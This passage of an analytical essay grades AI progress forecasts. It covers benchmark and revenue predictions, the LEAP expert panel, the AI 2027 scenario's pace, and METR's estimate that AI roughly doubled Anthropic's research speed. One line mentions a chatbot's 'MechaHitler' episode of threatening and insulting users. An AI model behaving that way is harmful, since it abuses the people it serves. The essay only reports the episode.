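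Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results, working with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
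| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look almost perfect, but many participants made their FrontierMath forecasts after much of the rise had already happened. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. About two thirds of those on the final leaderboard answered after that, so they had to predict a rise of 16 percentage points instead of 38. The RE-Bench result is based on only five of the test's seven problems and on one model, which may not have been the best available.

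The forecasters were a little too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They knew companies competed hard on this test, and they expected scores to approach its practical limit of around 90%. Their Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some thought the test sounded difficult and didn't extend the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

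The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these answers is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. The largest error was on weapons, where forecasters doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise.

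Their largest underestimate was of revenue. They expected about half of what the three companies earned, even though they were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies were at about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth. They wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, and it grew 4.8-fold.

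Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* infers that AI is roughly on track for 2030 because forecasters with a median of 2030 were about right on benchmarks, though it calls this inference naive. The similar accuracy of the two groups weakens the inference, because the same reasoning would show that AI is on track for the later dates.

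The organisations behind the survey describe the 2030 milestone differently. The AI Futures Project says it means AI better than people at every *cognitive* task, while Epoch AI reads it as every task, apparently including those that need robots. A forecast of factory automation would differ by years depending on which definition it used.

Some staff of the AI Futures Project entered too. Of those who agreed to be named, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. These are strong results for one-year forecasts, though staff who did badly could stay anonymous. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of scoring. Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo each overestimated progress on one of the two tests closest to AI research and programming, RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified.

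### A panel of established experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, invites people whom governments might consult. This avoids a common objection to the AI Digest survey, that enthusiasts chose to take it. The panel's 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys will run monthly until 2028.

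Forecasts differed little between types of expert. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Economists on the panel were not noticeably more sceptical than people from AI companies. But individuals within each group disagreed a great deal.

Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 and 2040, but some of its forecasts already look too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It did this by solving five of fifteen problems, however, and with so few problems each one changes the score a lot. A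 reader of the post pointed out that earlier models had each solved only one problem but had solved three between them.

The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours.

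| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Even chance of an 8-hour horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

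The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, or nine months at that pace, but the experts' median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2030. Medians from separate questions may not reflect any one person's view, but taken at face value, the experts expected the trend to continue to the end of the year and then almost stop, which they would need a reason to expect.

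Some forecasts of time horizons were too low, but one that Cotra made in January 2026 has held up well. Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March Cotra thought the forecast looked much too cautious, but in November METR's best result for a public model was 27 hours. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

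### The prize problems

The panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would do this for another by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance by 2030 at about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

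In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of computer-checkable argument, which independent mathematicians ran through several proof-checking programs the next day. The panel had thought such a result unlikely by 2030, but two came within about a year.

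The panel's forecast for 2030 could still officially come true, because under the question's rules a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. It waited seven years for the one problem solved earlier, and a similar wait would put the next award in 2033. The panel's 20% for 2030 may be low partly because some panellists had read these rules and allowed for the delay.

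Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 40% for 2030. He was influenced most by a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, though a competitor solved one first. The executives who promised driverless cars were much less reliable, and so was Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. A company head's statement seems most useful when it concerns one defined problem that the company's staff are already working on.

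### What "AGI by 2050" means on this panel

Newspapers could easily report that experts expect AGI in 2050. That is the panel's median in the spring of 2026, but it comes with several conditions. The panel's definition requires a commercially available AI that:

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by 2025 standards
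- costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

This is a demanding standard. An AI that surpassed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants would fail it if it were worse than good schoolteachers at the non-physical parts of teaching. A footnote in the same announcement instead defines the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of tasks, an even higher bar for each task. The milestone doesn't involve robots, so the date is not a direct forecast of factory automation.

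The question is also about when more than half of the panel will *agree* that such AI exists. The 2050 median assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the conditional probability that it happens by a given year gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
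| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, several years later than the date a headline would give. The same table shows a one in five chance by 2039, which is high enough to matter to anyone planning a factory.

The wording of an earlier question made its result easy to misread. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would pick each description in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first report presented as the chance of that scenario. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, including titotal, pointed out that these are different quantities. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

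Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it did and 15% to say so if it didn't. The expert should then forecast that 22.5% of the panel will say it happened (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15), which is more than double the expert's own probability. Some panellists probably did this calculation while others just gave their own probability, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the result. Asking about a future vote was sensible because it gives the researchers something to score, but they could have asked for the probability as well.

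Critics also objected to the answer options. Even the "slow" option has AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. People who expected less than that could only choose "slow", and the lack of a lower option may have made faster progress look like the middle of the range.

### Which things forecasters underestimate

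In these exercises, forecasters most often underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, programming and hacking contests. Companies train models directly on such problems. They also choose which tests to compete on, and organisers of forecasting contests tend to ask about those same tests, so the questions favour the areas where AI is improving fastest. Forecasters also judge difficulty by how hard a problem is for people. Mayland named this as a likely source of error before AI solved the prize problems, since problems that are very hard for people can be easy for AI, and vice versa.

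Forecasters overestimated public concern and climate equipment, and they may have overestimated driverless taxis too. The median expert on the panel expected driverless taxis to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024, which would require the share to double roughly every eight months. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027. Waymo's fleet has since grown at about the pace Mayland assumed, although the company's plans for 2027 would require faster growth.

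One-year predictions by the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, show a similar split. Its writers have graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Up to 2024, the predictions scored 75% on what companies would do with the technology and 63% on research, but 44% on hardware and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The last two categories had only four predictions each, so their exact scores mean little.

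The writers grade their own predictions, and five of the ten in the latest batch were partial hits, the category where lenient grading is easiest. They also gave no probabilities, and a 48% hit rate could be good or bad depending on how unlikely the events were. The explanations are more useful than the total. Most misses got the timing wrong. In 2018, for instance, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It was right about the conflict but several years early. Other predictions identified the right trend but named the wrong company.

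### From a score to an automated job

These records give some support to forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead, particularly those from people who extend past trends and then allow for higher scores than the trends suggest. Forecasting automation also requires predicting how test scores translate into automated work, and almost none of the graded questions tested that.

RE-Bench shows how large the gap can be between matching experts on a benchmark and doing their work. METR designed it to measure progress towards automating AI research, and set the scale so that human experts score 1. The best AI passed that score in 2025, much as the forecasters had predicted. But models given a whole research project in late 2026 still couldn't match a good human result, so a forecast that AI could replace AI researchers once it passed that score would already be wrong by more than a year. Epoch AI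 notes that the test's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

In follow-up studies, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Its November 2026 tests included some that need judgement, and models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is also hard to train for, because it takes months to learn whether the choice was good.

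The long-running disagreement about timelines is mostly about how benchmark gains translate into automation. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect automation to take decades, if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. It cites Lifland and Ege Erdil as two forecasters who differ in this way. More forecasting contests about test scores won't settle their dispute, because both could predict every score correctly and still disagree about automation.

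The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the same point about usefulness. He says models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate that people with long timelines predict. The revenue result fits this view poorly, because customers paid almost twice as much as even the enthusiasts expected, which suggests they found the models useful.

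At the end of 2025, revenue of $30.4 billion a year equalled only about 0.1% of American GDP, and some of it came from abroad. If it grew 4.8-fold in each of the next three years, it would exceed $3 trillion, around a tenth of GDP, and it would then be very hard to argue that AI was impressive but not useful. One exceptional year is a poor basis for expecting three more, but revenue growth would test whether AI's abilities translate into economic effects, which benchmark scores can't do.

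## Grading a scenario while its dates are still passing

*AI 2027* depicts superintelligence arriving 33 months after its publication, and 20 of those months have now passed. Readers can already grade its early claims, but the most important ones, about AI taking over AI research, fall mostly in the remaining 13 months. A grader has to use the early results to estimate how late the later events will be.

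### From early results to later dates

The method in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are moving along it, and then move the remaining dates. To do this fairly, a grader should:

1. list the claims and their dates before the results come in, and decide what will count as meeting each claim and how to average the grades
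2. record what happened and when
3. calculate a pace multiplier for each claim and average them
4. divide the time from publication to each later event by that average.

The pace multiplier is

pace = months the story takes to reach a result ÷ months the real world takes.

For example, the leading AI company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October 2025, about six months after the story was published. The story's date is two months after publication if "June" means the start of the month and three if it means the end, so the real pace was between 33% and 50% of the story's. The team settled on 44%. Grades for early claims are often this imprecise, because a few weeks make a large difference when only a few months have passed.

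The takeoff in the story lasts from January to December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If events move at 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff starts after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, in December 2027, and ends after 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, in July 2029.

Dividing every date by the same number assumes that whatever slowed the early events will slow the later ones equally. That is a reasonable guess for trends that continue, but the takeoff depends on a feedback loop that had barely started in 2025, so the early grades hardly test it. The AI Futures Project adjusted its model for the slower future growth it expects in companies' computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

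### The authors' own grades

In February 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
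| AI's speedup of software research | Already substantial | Well behind |

The headline pace of 65% comes from averaging the grades by category, which gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, so the second method gives that subject a lot of weight. The team prefers to average by category because it is more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much companies will have.

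| Average used | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average moves the end of the takeoff by a year, though every row uses the same evidence. The team has a good reason for preferring categories, and it published the other figures too. But a grader who wanted an earlier or later date could find an equally good reason to use another row, so it is safer to choose the average when the scenario is published.

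The baseline also needs to be specified. On METR's measurements of time horizons at an 80% success rate, progress is at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but 66% of the pace in the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

The team graded the pace of AI's speedup of research at only 17%, which critics took to mean that the most important part of the forecast had failed. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had overestimated how much AI was helping when the story began, and that the speedup had since grown about as fast as they expected, from a lower starting level. A low grade can therefore come from a bad starting estimate as well as from slow progress.

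By August the team had raised its overall grade to between 70% and 90%. At those speeds, the takeoff would start between March and October 2027 and end between May 2028 and March 2029.

### Loose wording and outside graders

The AI Futures Project judged that most of the scenario's descriptive claims were on pace, but many of these claims are hard to get wrong. For example, the scenario describes AI agents that are "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, and companies that find uses for them anyway. The team called this broadly accurate. It also marked a long passage on how companies train their models as correct, but admitted that the passage was already true when the scenario came out.

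Other claims are too vague to grade without a judgement call. In the story, companies retrain their models so "frequently" that no model is ever quite finished. The team counted the faster pace of real releases as a success, but one reader took the passage to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have given it a B. The authors had also predicted that AI would no longer threaten or insult users unprompted in the extreme way it had in 2023 and 2024. They couldn't decide whether the "MechaHitler" episode contradicted this, because users had provoked some of the chatbot's behaviour.

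The team did mark down one descriptive claim that matters to the plot. It had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but now estimates the lead at 0 to 2 months.

Authors who grade their own forecasts tend to be generous with vague claims, because they know what they meant and readers can't check. The numerical grades are harder to inflate, and the authors were fairly strict with those.

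Outside graders have the opposite difficulty, because they have to guess what the authors meant. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws and that this skill had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch matched this to a line about Agent-1, which is a good hacker in late 2025 because of its training in coding, so under that reading the prediction came true a few months late. An independent tracker of 53 claims matched the same news to Agent-2, which appears in early 2027, and this would mean the prediction came true most of a year early.

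That tracker gives each claim one of six statuses:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three statuses cover 27 claims, or 51% of the total. But if a grader leaves out the 22 claims that are only emerging or not yet testable, the scenario is right on 27 of 31, or 87%. The tracker has no status for "wrong", so a claim can be graded late but never refuted. The tracker also checks its grades against the authors' own, so its rough agreement with them adds little evidence that the grades are correct.

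FutureSearch didn't calculate a score, but its forecaster saw "an unnerving number of parallels" with the story, including Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to about 40 organisations. Even so, the forecaster moved the forecast for superhuman coding only from 2032 to 2031. The small change seems right, because most of the parallels were about governments and security and don't show how soon AI will automate coding. The forecaster also noted that China had done little of what it does in the story.

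### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted widely used chatbots, enormous spending on training and American limits on chip exports to China. He expected the export limits in mid-2024 and AI that could play the negotiation game Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but both arrived in late 2022. He has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

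The order of events and general picture were impressive for a forecast written in 2021. But people remember this post because it did well, and many other forecasts from that year have been forgotten. It is also only one scenario, so it is weak evidence about how accurate the next one will be.

The post also allows a test of the pace multiplier. A grader at the end of 2022 would have found that the export limits and the Diplomacy milestone arrived more than twice as fast as in the story. In Kokotajlo's story, 2026 is the age of AI assistants that act for their users. At 2.5 times the story's pace, they would have arrived in the summer of 2023. They actually spread in 2025 and 2026, close to his original date, so shifting the dates would have made the forecast much worse. Two early events can't show the pace of everything else, particularly when one of them is a government's decision.

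The other well-known case is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. He forecast AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. One public scorecard rates three of its claims as on track: AI's growing abilities, how fast companies are adding computing power, and how much they are spending. It marks one claim as wrong, because freely available models haven't faded away and the best Chinese ones are only months behind. His forecasts of AGI by 2027 and a government-run AI project remain open.

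In another review, from March 2026, an AI model judged revenue to be the essay's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the review found $60 billion. This grade was premature and harsh. At the leading companies' 2025 growth rate of 4.8-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 billion in four months, about when the prediction was due. The review also didn't make clear whose revenue should count. One reader thought Anthropic alone was earning about $20 billion.

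Graders disagree most about the arms race. Some see no sign of one, because China's government has spent little on large AI projects and has discouraged imports of American chips. Others note that Chinese companies are much more competitive than they were in 2024. The essay seems to have predicted the direction of technology and investment correctly, but its political claims, which much of the argument depends on, are unresolved.

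### How the team's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has also revised its own forecasts. The table gives the medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later because of better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than they had expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why they moved them earlier again in April. New measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of how fast time horizons double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become far more useful. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need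 from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that lower requirement alone brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision.

In August, Lifland and colleagues described their forecasts as little changed, though Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

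### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. Only the company itself could check the listed *AI 2027* claim about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's staff came closer to checking this from outside than anyone had before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to test those models themselves.

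METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic trains less for benchmarks than its rivals do.

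Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

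Readers can't check that last step, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors move faster. That may be true, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

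Secrecy also caused some of the delay in learning about the acceleration. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside grader in the summer would have judged *AI 2027* to be further ahead of reality than it was.

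### From METR's estimate to a forecast

To compare METR's findings with the scenario, Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the speedup that comes from AI. They put it at 1.7. A simple calculation gives the same figure, because if AI causes 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They now calculate that progress on this measure is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

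Reaching in 19 months what takes 24 in the story is a pace of 126%. If the whole scenario had run at that pace, the takeoff would have started in September 2026, but METR found in October that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Time horizons also appear to be behind the scenario. The team's April 2025 model, run at the story's speed, reaches a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The best public model in November had a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, and its horizon at 80% must be shorter. Even at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 27 hours to 120 takes almost eight months. Unreleased models may be closer, but progress seems to be ahead of the scenario on one central measure and behind it on another.

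Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must multiply research labour by about 10 to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better methods are only part of AI progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If research labour and chips for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. The estimate rises to about 10 because ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them 12 times faster.

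The match with Cotra's figure is less impressive than it looks. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI provided even a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their colleagues they would give up to avoid going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40%, which Tadepalli converts into a speedup of about 1.3. That figure understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant, but it is far below 12.

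Tadepalli's other objection is stronger. METR ruled out *training* compute as the main cause, but a company whose researchers have become more productive would also give them more computing power for *experiments*. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's own share of the acceleration below 50% once this is included. The distinction matters for a forecast because a company can move chips from other uses into research only until it runs short of them. That limit applies even if AI still caused the change by giving the company a reason to buy the chips.

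The next table applies the simple calculation above to different readings of METR's data.

| Overall speedup | AI's part, if it caused 80% | AI's part, if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all companies' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A speedup of 1.20 would not have surprised him, while 1.72 would have shocked nearly everyone who had published a number. Choosing between the two figures depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic removed.

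The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The faster growth is still an acceleration, but a one-time jump shouldn't be projected into 2027.

### What the team did with the evidence

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the 1.7 into a date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gives the summer of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks AI handles gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own speedup gives mid-2028. The dates are close together, but most of the methods use data from the same company over the same few months, so an error in those data would affect most of the dates.

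They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance, so this result comes from a small and unusual set of simulations in a model that had just failed an important test. They looked for the reason it failed but couldn't settle on one. They were sensible to rely on simpler methods as well.

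Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not always as far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI automating its own research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli adds that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but that people with long timelines mostly doubt the step from there to AI that beats experts at everything, which METR's figures don't measure.

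### What the revisions show

A good forecaster should change a forecast when new evidence arrives, even though moving from 2028 to 2030 and back to 2027 can look like guessing. There are two ways to tell good revisions from bad ones.

If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance but expects next month's news to raise that to 70%, the forecast should already be higher than 50%. A sound forecaster should expect the possible rises and falls in a probability, weighted by their likelihood, to cancel out. This rule applies less neatly to medians. If an event has the same small chance of happening every month, its median date moves a month later each month that nothing happens. An unbiased forecaster's median can therefore drift later for a long time and then jump earlier after a breakthrough. But Kokotajlo's AGI median moved two to three years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and this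 drift explains only about nine months of that change.

In 2026 the team then moved its dates earlier three times. Three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a mistake. Mowshowitz argues more convincingly that part of the November change was predictable. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasters had reasons to discount a company's account of its own success, as the promises about driverless cars show. Still, a forecaster who gave that estimate even moderate weight would have changed their dates in September, so the team probably reacted too slowly.

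The size of a revision gives a further check on a forecaster's calibration. If a calibrated forecaster starts with a probability p, the squares of all the later changes should add up on average to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. In August, Lifland gave the easier milestone, the Automated Coder, a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so he can hardly have given a Superhuman AI Researcher more than 20% by the end of 2027. Three months later, he gives it more than 50%. Starting from 20%, the square of that change is at least 0.3² = 0.09, which is more than half of the 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 that he should have expected over the whole life of the forecast.

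Such a large change could mean that the August range was too narrow, the new evidence was unusually strong, or he overreacted to evidence that is weaker than it looks. It could also be a rare surprise, since a forecaster who follows ten independent measures has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one result that had only a 4% probability. But this was one of the most important measures in the model.

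| Explanation | Chance before the report | Chance of such a report if true | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range was sound and this was a rare surprise | 60% | 3% | 13% |
| The range was too narrow | 20% | 30% | 43% |
| The report overstates AI's effect | 20% | 30% | 43% |

Rare luck starts as the most likely explanation but becomes the least likely. The other two remain equally likely because no public evidence clearly separates them. If the range was too narrow, forecasters should move their dates and widen their ranges, but if the report overstates the effect, they should move their dates part of the way back. Anthropic's own estimate of at least 1.5 gives some reason to think the range was too narrow, while Tadepalli's argument about chips for experiments gives some reason to think the report overstates the effect.

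The November forecast will be hard to grade unless someone defines its terms now. It applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount, so graders need to decide how long a delay must be, and how many companies it must affect, to count. They also need a way to recognise a Superhuman AI Researcher from outside the company, because the definition depends on which researchers a company would choose to keep, and no company is likely to test that.

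## Turning conflicting forecasts into probabilities and decisions

A company that must decide in 2027 whether to build a factory can't wait for forecasters to agree about AI. Published dates for AGI run from 2026 to the 2050s, partly because people use the term for different events. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). That month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

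How people define AGI affects the policies they recommend as well as the dates they forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 exercises in which players' recommendations changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### What each forecaster is dating

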